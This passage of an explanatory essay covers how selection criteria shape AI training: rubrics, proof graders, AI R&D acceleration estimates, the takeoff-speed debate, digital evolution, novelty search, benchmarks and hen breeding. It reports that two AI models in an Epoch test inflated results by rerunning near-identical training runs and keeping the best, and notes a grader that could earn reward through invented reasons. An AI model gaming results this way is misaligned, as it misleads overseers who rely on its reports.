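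A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as a model trains on it. When Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one for creative writing, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve on the starting model's. In their alternative, the researchers add a new item to the rubric every 100 training steps. The new item gets half the total weight and the older items split the other half equally, so with five items, each of the older four counts for 12.5%. A frozen copy of the starting model compares attempts in pairs, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

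This training kept improving the model for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. On one benchmark it beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for the fixed rubric. On another, which gives each model a score, the two methods nearly tied at 80.9 and 80.3, up from 77.0. These gains are relative to a small model's own earlier writing, so they don't show that the method could make a leading model write better than good human writers. The frozen judge presumably also stops helping once the drafts differ only in ways it can't detect.

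### Training a grader for proofs

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning, and some problems require a proof rather than an answer. Checking a proof written in ordinary language takes a reader who can follow it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model to act as that reader.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader learned to predict these scores, earning $1 - |s' - s|$ for a prediction $s'$ when the true score was $s$. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons, so the team trained a second grader to check whether the flaws the first one reported were real. With this feedback, the average quality of the first grader's reports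 rose from 0.85 to 0.96 by the second grader's own rating, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. Apart from a check on format, its reward was

$$R = 0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{self-assessment score}$$

A perfect proof that the model assesses accurately earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly identifies its flaws and nothing if the model calls it perfect, so the model does better by admitting failure than by bluffing.

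As the proofs improved, their remaining flaws became harder to spot. The team therefore graded each new proof many times and used the second grader to confirm the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

Mathematical experts gave the finished model's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, which is over 4,000 gradings before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 gradings, for up to 16 rounds. If each grading has an independent 5% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of the 64 will catch it 96% of the time. But if the grader can't detect that kind of flaw, repeating the check doesn't help.

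Shao and colleagues' result is strong evidence that training can turn slow expert judgement into a usable automatic score. But proofs are a favourable case, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as valid and can point to the step where a bad proof fails. There is no such agreement about short stories. A learned grader can also fail when a model is trained heavily to score well on it.

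### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Rubrics and the use of a second grader both break a judgement into easier ones. Another approach is to break up the work. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that an agent facing a task with only a weak overall check could find parts with stronger checks and search for solutions to those. For example, if nobody supplies tests for a program, the agent can write some from the instructions and then look for code that passes them.

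When work that is hard to check is split into parts that are easier to check, every part can pass while the whole fails. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. Sometimes the difficulty lies entirely in combining the parts. It is easy to make a medical test that never misses a disease, by calling everyone ill, or one that never raises a false alarm, by calling everyone healthy, but it is hard to make one that does both. Splitting works best when the parts don't constrain each other much, or when a separate check covers how they fit together.

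### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Skills that models learn from training on final answers carry over incompletely, even within mathematics. Shao and colleagues report that models trained this way scored close to the maximum in some competitions, yet still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted obviously flawed ones. Training on code and maths is therefore unlikely to make models better at everything, so developers may still need criteria for other kinds of work.

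*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes a study in which training combined automatically scored problems with open questions scored with rubrics. The mixture worked better than either alone. This suggests that the two kinds of training complement each other, but each may have improved only its own kind of task.

Evidence from leading models is mixed on whether the gap between open-ended and checkable tasks is growing. Motwani and colleagues write that it has widened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify. But agents' scores on human-judged freelance projects have risen steeply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's tasks and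 that none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results. These results show that a gap exists but not whether it is growing.

A cleaner test would train copies of one model for different amounts of time only on checkable tasks, then have people compare the copies' work on other tasks without knowing which copy produced it. Until someone does this with a leading model, the most reasonable interpretation is that skills carry over to open-ended work, but not enough to make direct training on it pointless.

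### AI research as the test case

Much of AI research can be scored. A new training method can be judged by whether it reaches a given loss with less compute, and a new model by whether it beats the last one on a benchmark. But getting these scores can take a lot of compute. OpenRSI, an early-stage project, is turning AI development work into tasks with fixed automatic checks, and one of its pretraining tasks takes 18,432 GPU-hours per run. Choosing what to study is even harder to score, because a promising direction can fail for months before it works, and a poor one can produce an early gain by luck.

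To test whether AI could do the whole job, Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for training a model further after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique developed by people that neither model had seen. In this technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

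On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and when compared at similar running times, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to Sol. According to Owen's full report (2026), Fable 5's method achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). This works because training results vary by chance. If you run a useless method ten times, the best result will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A noisy score can therefore improve through more attempts as well as better ideas, so a person has to check the research before anyone can rely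 on it.

The models had trouble carrying out the method as well as thinking of it. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still fell short of its result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. GPT-6 Astra did best, by building on a partial version it apparently remembered. The test covers only one human discovery, which Epoch could choose because it had already worked. Many human projects with the same budget would also have found nothing.

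### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI doesn't have to do research alone to speed it up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the combined output of people and AI. A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

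| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. AI still couldn't, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

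Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

The estimate has the same limitation as the trends in time horizons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to more complex work. A doubling on this index shows that Anthropic is improving faster at producing models that do well on well-specified tasks, but not that it is choosing research directions twice as well.

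Other measures of research speed also have problems. METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Counting code is more objective but covers only part of the job. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

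### Will growth feed on itself or run into judgement?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two. Progress comes partly from using more compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and growth in compute hasn't changed, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so that

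$$\text{speed of improvement in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute for experiments}}$$

With the same compute, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. The answer is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute have equal weight, though. If labour had an exponent of two thirds instead of one half, the ninefold increase would fall to about fivefold.

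If better AI keeps making AI research faster, each improvement could speed up the next. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and doubling the speed again requires as much progress as used to take two years. That doubling would take one year. If each later doubling required the same amount of progress, the next would take six months and the one after that three, and the whole series would finish within two years. If each doubling required twice as much progress as the last, every one would take a year. If it required three times as much, they would take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and the acceleration would fade. The outcome therefore depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI speeds up the search.

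*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace; Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

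The other forecast is that judgement will limit growth. If a share $s$ of the work stays at its old speed and AI makes the rest $a$ times faster, the total speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/a}$$

Suppose choosing projects and interpreting ambiguous results takes 20% of researchers' time. Making everything else ten times faster would then make research 3.6 times faster overall, and no further improvement in the rest could make it more than five times faster. Epoch's test and the poor results on METR's judgement tasks support this forecast. But if Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, the same arithmetic implies that work AI can't speed up takes less than a tenth of researchers' time. That share could also shrink as AI learns to judge research, perhaps from rubrics and trained graders like those that worked for medicine and proofs.

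Both forecasts are compatible with a doubling so far, since people at Anthropic still choose the research directions while AI does much of the work that is easy to specify. They differ on whether the pace will keep rising once that work is nearly free. An index made of well-specified tasks could keep accelerating for some time even if AI's research judgement did not improve. Repeating Epoch's test with newer models and discoveries that aren't in their training data would be more informative, because the test requires the model to judge what is worth trying.

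## What happens to abilities that are not selected for?

Training improves many abilities that no score measures directly, such as the arithmetic a model learns from predicting text. These abilities may not grow steadily, even when the ones developers train and test do. The best-known argument for expecting sudden jumps is based on human evolution.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the 500 million years since animals diversified in the Cambrian period. Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to how the animals lived, but after the second, humans developed mathematics, guns and spaceships. If a modest change to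 a brain can have such effects, a modest change to an AI system might too. This is a common argument for a sudden takeoff, the forecasters' term for the transition to extremely powerful AI.

### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that the human case tells us little about AI. His reply has three premises:

1. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
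2. Selection improves the selected trait smoothly, but other traits can change suddenly.
3. AI developers will select for usefulness.

If all three are true, AI should become more useful smoothly, even though human abilities jumped.

The reason for the first premise is that being slightly better at science hardly helps a chimpanzee leave offspring, so simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at it could go unused for millions of years. Selection also can't favour a skill just because distant descendants will need it. Sharing knowledge helps the whole group but does little for the individual who shares it. Once these skills began to help individuals leave offspring, they could improve quickly because the simple changes were still available.

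Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have opened one much earlier. AI companies likewise look for anything that makes their products more useful, so they should find the easy gains early and in small steps.

Smooth progress can still be very fast. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with less than 3% now, when output takes roughly 25 years to double. He expects weaker but already important AI systems to come before the most powerful ones, which would give people some warning, though he also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

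### Could chimpanzees easily have developed culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tests the argument with two questions. He gives a 50% chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems.

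If the two answers were independent and Christiano needed both, his argument would have a 15% chance of holding. A commenter asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that a debate this many steps removed from the original question leaves out most of the relevant considerations. He also thought the two questions were closely linked, so multiplying the numbers gives only a rough idea of his view.

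In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the first question has an obvious answer. Simple changes must exist, or humans would not have evolved. Ngo explained that he meant changes that moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce in perhaps 100,000 years. He had three possible explanations for why other species lack advanced culture:

| Explanation | Ngo's credence that it matters most |
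|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful until an animal's other mental and social skills are near human level | 40% |
| Evolution did not select for culture directly | 45% |
| Culture is too complex for animals without those other skills to acquire | 15% |

Christiano's argument depends on the second explanation. Under the other two, progress might be abrupt even if someone selected for culture from the start.

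To show how culture could suddenly become useful, Ngo considers how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $f$, the expected length of the chain, counting the attempt that finally fails, is

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

A skill that is passed on with 90% accuracy is lost after 10 transmissions on average, compared with 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% therefore doubles how long the skill lasts, so a gradual improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. An AI agent's time horizon grows quickly for the same reason when its error rate per step falls.

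One commenter pointed out that this works for a single skill, but some skills are easier to copy than others. Animals might learn to pass on fishing long before they could pass on house-building, so the total number of skills they could preserve might rise gradually. Ngo agreed that his example wasn't conclusive. He added that accurate copying matters more when some skills depend on others, because losing one skill also means losing the skills that depend on it.

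There is also evidence against the explanation that favours Christiano. Culture needs several participants, since a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies. These problems could weaken selection for culture, but many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar problems, often starting with relatives. Ngo still considered this explanation the most likely because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of intensive breeding.

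Shah thought it misleading to say that evolution had overlooked culture. He compared the human case to a physics student who later needs abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of all their practice in physics. The student's ability in algebra jumps only because they hadn't been studying algebra before. Shah expected that monkeys bred for signs of intelligence and culture would progress towards civilisation much more continuously than our ancestors did. Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree. Nobody has run that experiment, and the human case alone can't settle the question because it followed only one path.

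### Will developers select for the right abilities?

Even if evolution missed an easy improvement, developers might miss it too. Ngo points to neural networks, which many AI researchers dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* set out the limits of simple ones. He also suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could transform the prospects of chimpanzees.

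An overlooked idea can have a larger effect if it arrives later, when more compute is available. Suppose performance grows as the tenth root of compute under an old method and the fifth root under a new one. With 1,000 units of compute, switching methods raises performance from 2 to 4. With ten billion units, it raises performance from 10 to 100. In this example, compute and insight are complements, because each makes the other more valuable. If they are substitutes, more compute makes insights less important and smooths progress. Ngo thinks they used to be closer to substitutes, when AI systems relied on human knowledge of each subject, but may now be closer to complements.

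Shah replied that progress can be smooth even if developers aren't good at optimising. If they keep judging systems by usefulness, even clumsy improvements should accumulate gradually. He also found it odd to argue that less insight would lead to more jumps, because the jump to nuclear weapons came from people understanding physics better. Ngo answered that people can be clever enough to make breakthroughs but still spend years looking in the wrong direction, while the potential gain grows.

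Training selects for low prediction error, passed tests and high ratings rather than for the usefulness that companies want. Ngo warns that developers may train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over. Progress could then be smooth on the measured tasks while other important abilities change suddenly, as Christiano's second premise allows.

OpenAI's early GPT models improved steadily at what training selected for, but some of the useful by-products came as a surprise. Matthew Barnett observed that the models' scores on a standard test of text prediction mostly continued an existing trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this trend had not indicated which practical abilities would appear at which score, as Alexander recounts.

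Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in practical measures too, such as revenue, jobs or benchmark results. Leading agents' time horizons have since grown rapidly but fairly steadily, though the tasks used to measure them resemble those that developers train on. This supports his prediction for abilities that people measure and try to improve, but provides much less evidence about abilities that nobody is testing.

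### Could a small change still have large effects?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, accepts that selecting directly for general ability should make progress look at least somewhat different from human evolution. But he thinks human evolution also shows what kinds of minds are possible. Selection for making stone handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could eventually design nuclear power stations, and evolution reached those brains from chimpanzee-like ones without adding many genes. He concludes that a small design change can make a mind much more general, regardless of what the process that found the change was selecting for.

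Christiano's first premise could explain why evolution took so long to find such a change, but it doesn't establish that developers would approach it gradually. However, *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, so there were intermediate stages between chimpanzees and modern humans. Developers who selected for generality might find and sell weaker versions first. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows a jump is possible but gives little reason to think one is likely.

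His other objection is that having most of the ingredients of an invention doesn't necessarily bring most of the benefit. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had built a currency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Thresholds can have the same effect. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, but grows if the average is 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the expected number of neutrons is about 22,000 times smaller than at the start in the first case and 22,000 times larger in the second.

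Alexander doubts that AI has a comparable threshold. AI systems already help with research, though they can't yet do all of it. He therefore gives the comparison with chimpanzees little weight. But a threshold in AI's ability to improve itself would be a problem for Christiano's second premise, because usefulness could then jump even though developers had been selecting for it all along.

### Humans began to keep what they learned

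*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) offers another explanation for the jump in human abilities. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster.) Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn disappears when they die, because only genetic changes reliably pass from one generation to the next. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned too.

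Pope estimates the size of this effect by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.2\text{ billion updates}$$

If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still retains the equivalent of about 100,000 updates per generation, while genetic evolution makes one. These inputs are rough guesses, but even if culture kept only one part in ten million, it would still be more than 100 times as fast as genetic evolution.

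AI developers don't waste learning on a comparable scale. They spend most of their training compute on a few large models, rather than training many small models for billions of steps each and then deleting them. They often start again when they build a new model, but the new model usually gets much more compute than the last one. If each model gets four times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined used only a third as much as the new one, so even perfect reuse of their learning would add only a third to the compute behind the new model.

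Chimpanzees also pass on some learned skills, so culture did not begin with humans. Pope's explanation fits well with Ngo's copying example, since gradually more accurate copying could let learners build on skills that would previously have died out. The human jump may then have required both steady improvement in brains and a large supply of learning that earlier animals had wasted.

Today's AI agents lose some learning in a similar way. An agent may spend hours working out how a company's software fits together, then lose that knowledge when the task ends unless it leaves notes. A reliable way to build such lessons into later models could speed up progress. But the gain should be much smaller than the one Pope describes in humans, because developers use far less than a billion times as much compute to run agents as to train them.

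Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AI systems could speed up AI research or collect new training data that makes them more capable. For example, an AI might run and analyse biology experiments much faster than people can, then learn from the results. He expects these processes to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thinks developers should study them directly instead of relying on comparisons with evolution. The main objection to Christiano's third premise does not apply to Pope's argument, because his argument does not depend on developers selecting for the right abilities.

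### Rewarding the steps as well as the goal

We have assumed so far that selecting for an ability is a good way to get it. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, using digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. The original organism had 50 instructions and could do nothing useful except copy itself.

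The researchers rewarded organisms for performing up to nine logic functions. The hardest was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a one wherever they match and a zero wherever they differ. An output with even one wrong digit earned no reward. Performing EQU made an organism's program run 32 times as fast, which helped it reproduce, while the simplest functions doubled its speed. Each population had 3,600 organisms and evolved for almost 16,000 generations, based on how fast the original organism reproduced.

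| What the researchers rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

Without rewards for simpler functions, EQU never evolved, even though those populations tested an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{70}$ possible programs of the original length, and without those rewards selection could not favour programs that were part of the way to EQU.

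No particular step was essential, since at least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 sets of rewards in the middle row. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. What mattered was having enough useful steps, because organisms could build EQU from parts that had evolved for other functions.

Some of the steps were harmful at first. In one population that Lenski and colleagues studied closely, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first EQU depended on a harmful mutation that had occurred just before it, so a rule that rejected every drop in fitness would have blocked those paths.

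The experiment also qualifies Christiano's premise that progress is smooth on whatever selection favours. In the population just described, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed a function worth a factor of four. Even with that loss, the organism's total reward for logic functions rose eightfold in one step, although the researchers were selecting for that reward. Progress is more likely to be smooth when a criterion rewards many small improvements.

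Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had set up convenient steps towards the goal. They replied that, according to evolutionary theory, complex features need such steps to evolve. AI developers also have to provide steps, through pretraining and easier problems, because a model learns little from problems it always fails when the reward depends only on passing or failing.

### Searching for novelty instead of the goal

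Sometimes rewarding progress towards a goal makes the goal harder to reach. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you first have to push them further in. Researchers call a problem deceptive if the score steers the search away from the path to the solution.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal while choosing which candidates to develop. It rewards candidates for behaving differently from the others and from earlier ones. A typical score is

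$$\text{novelty} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k}{k}$$

where $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the differences between a candidate's behaviour and the $k$ most similar behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour could simply be where it ends up.

A dead end might be separated from the goal by a wall, so that a robot can get within one metre of the goal but no closer, while the correct route first leads eight metres away. If robots are scored on closeness to the goal, selection favours those that stay in the dead end. Under novelty search, the first robot to reach the dead end scores well, but once many have ended up there, another gets almost nothing. Robots that explore elsewhere score higher, and one of them may eventually find the way through.

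In a deceptive maze, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search produced successful robots after testing significantly fewer candidates than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. The result held when they used more detailed descriptions of behaviour. Simulated two-legged robots also walked significantly further when trained with novelty search.

Stanley has described a similar problem with pictures. People had bred an image resembling a skull by repeatedly choosing pictures that interested them. A program that instead selected pictures for their similarity to the skull usually failed to reproduce it, even after 30,000 generations. The earlier pictures in the skull's ancestry hadn't looked like skulls, so the program's selection criterion didn't favor pictures like them.

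Novelty search works when there are relatively few meaningfully different behaviours. When walls limit where a robot can go, exploring new places eventually leads it to the goal. In an endless open field, it could keep finding new places forever. Text has the same problem. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible sequences of 100 words, and almost all are nonsense, so a language model rewarded only for novelty would keep producing new nonsense.

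Someone also has to decide which differences count, and a bad choice can make the search useless. For example, if two robots reach the same place at different speeds, the definition of novelty determines whether their behaviors count as different. Novelty is therefore still a selection criterion, though it doesn't measure closeness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley say it is not a panacea, and their results don't show that ignoring goals is generally best.

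Developers can combine the two approaches by selecting for performance while keeping a varied collection of candidates, as the program searches described earlier do. Judging an agent by its descendants' success also credits useful stepping stones. But developers can judge descendants only after producing them, so they may never discover the value of a candidate they neglect.

### Do benchmarks starve ideas that would pay off later?

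Selection also applies to AI research methods. Those that score well on benchmarks attract researchers, funding and publications, while others may disappear before anyone learns what they could do. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that reliance on benchmarks is making this problem worse.

Lotfi and colleagues borrow the biological idea of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another. Some bones in the mammalian ear, for example, once formed part of the jaw. Ideas can also become useful for new purposes, but only if someone preserves them long enough. Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax".

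In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers switched from neural networks to a rival method called support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the time. Neural networks became dominant only after researchers had better training methods, more data and chips originally designed to render graphics. Similarly, researchers had tried neural machine translation by 1997, but statistical methods led the translation benchmarks until the mid-2010s.

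New methods start at a disadvantage because established ones have benefited from years of tuning, specialised software and suitable hardware. A researcher with a different approach may have to recreate much of this before a benchmark comparison is fair. An idea that could eventually be much better may score worse for years, and its supporters may run out of money before it catches up.

However, benchmarks gave AI researchers an agreed way to compare competing theories of intelligence. They had lacked one from the 1950s to the 1980s, when the field went through cycles of excitement and disappointment. Funders such as DARPA, the US military's research agency, then began to support shared tasks with fixed data and automatic scoring. The statistician David Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and open competitions help researchers compare methods and build on each other's work quickly.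 Benchmarks can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance, as in 2012, when a neural network's success on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, persuaded many researchers to return to the approach.

The historical examples give stronger evidence of delay than of permanent loss, since every idea in them eventually succeeded. It is also unclear how much benchmarks contributed to the delay, because neural networks might have had to wait for more data and faster chips even if they had remained popular. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the inventions that never happened. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential.

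They also cite evidence that research has become narrower. One study found that the range of topics in AI research had stagnated and that more work focused on methods that need a lot of data and compute. But industry funding and the high cost of computing could have contributed to this, as the paper acknowledges. Another study, of 41 million papers, found that AI tools increased individual scientists' output while narrowing the topics they studied collectively. This study is about the effects of using AI in science, so it provides little evidence about benchmarks.

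If benchmarks discourage useful ideas, Christiano's third premise becomes weaker. Companies may want anything that makes AI more useful but fail to fund ideas that don't yet improve benchmark scores. Compute keeps growing while an idea is neglected, so the idea may have a larger effect when someone develops it. Benchmark results could therefore rise smoothly for years before a neglected method causes a jump. With so many people now working on AI, a simple oversight is less likely, unless most of them follow the same benchmarks.

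Lotfi and colleagues worry most about research on making AI safe and understandable. People disagree about what it means for an AI system to act in accordance with human values, whereas they usually agree on whether a photograph contains a bird. A safety benchmark may lead researchers to optimise one questionable definition before they have found a better one. Lotfi and colleagues don't reject such benchmarks, but they argue that researchers should first check whether a benchmark measures what matters.

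The paper proposes that conferences rank papers in several ways, so that a novel idea can be accepted without beating the best existing method. Funders could also use lotteries to choose between proposals of similar quality, and give unusual projects a limited period to develop. Some of these projects would fail, and the paper does not estimate how many would have to succeed to justify the cost. It recommends tracking projects after that period ends, which would start to provide an estimate.

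## How does a different criterion change the system that results?

A selection criterion affects what a system is like as well as how fast it improves. The clearest evidence comes from cases where people changed the criterion and little else, and one of the best known involves hens.

### Breeding the cage instead of the hen

Egg farms often keep hens in shared cages, where they may peck each other to death. Breeders traditionally kept candidates in separate cages and chose the best layers, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, so a hen's score couldn't reflect how she treated others. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment with a different rule. He put hens with the same father in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family as a group. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports the results after four more generations:

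| Yearly result | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The hens lived twice as many days while their laying rate rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the hens died no more often than hens from an unselected line kept one to a cage.

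These figures alone can't rule out other changes over the years, such as better care. But *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a direct comparison of individual and group selection, starting from the same flock. Selecting individual hens made survival worse. The individually selected hens pulled out each other's feathers, killed more of their cage mates and laid fewer eggs over the year, while the group-selected hens had nearly perfect plumage.

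Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how breeding from the best individuals can backfire. In a group of $n$ animals, the total effect of one animal's genes is

$$A_D + (n-1)A_S$$

where $A_D$ is the effect on its own performance and $A_S$ is the effect on each of its companions. Suppose a hen's genes add 20 eggs to her own total but cost each of her eight cage mates five. She looks like an excellent layer, but her total effect is $20 - 40 = -20$. If every hen in the flock inherits these genes, each one lays 20 fewer eggs than before.

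A score that ignores companions can also miss most of what breeding could improve. Muir and colleagues estimated these effects for the weight of Japanese quail kept 16 to a cage. The heritable variance in a bird's effect on its own weight was 24.6. With its effects on 15 companions included, the variance was

$$24.6 + 2 \times 15 \times (-1.2) + 15^2 \times 1.04 = 222.6$$

or nine times as much. The −1.2 is negative because birds with genes for growing well tended to hold others back.

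Researchers bred two lines of quail for weight, with the same feed, crowding and selection intensity. In one line, half-siblings shared a cage, so an aggressive family lowered its own scores. In the other, each cage held birds from different families. The line caged with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round of breeding, compared with 0.13 for the other, and 6.6% of its birds died, compared with 8.5%. The breeders ranked both lines with the same formula, but changing which birds shared a cage changed what the formula rewarded.

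Group selection keeps or rejects whole families, which increases inbreeding and so limits later gains. Muir and colleagues calculate that a score giving the group only 20% of the weight would do nearly as well.

### Why tests reward confident guessing

A test that counts only right answers doesn't measure the harm a wrong answer does to someone who believes it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such tests are a large part of why models keep hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods as fact.

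The problem starts in pretraining. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. A model can learn that a date usually follows "her birthday is", but not which date. It minimizes its loss by spreading its probability over the whole year, so any date it writes is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that this happens even if the training text contains no errors. They turn the model into a judge, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then test this judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, and show that, for a model whose probabilities are well calibrated,

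$$\text{rate of writing errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misjudging statements}$$

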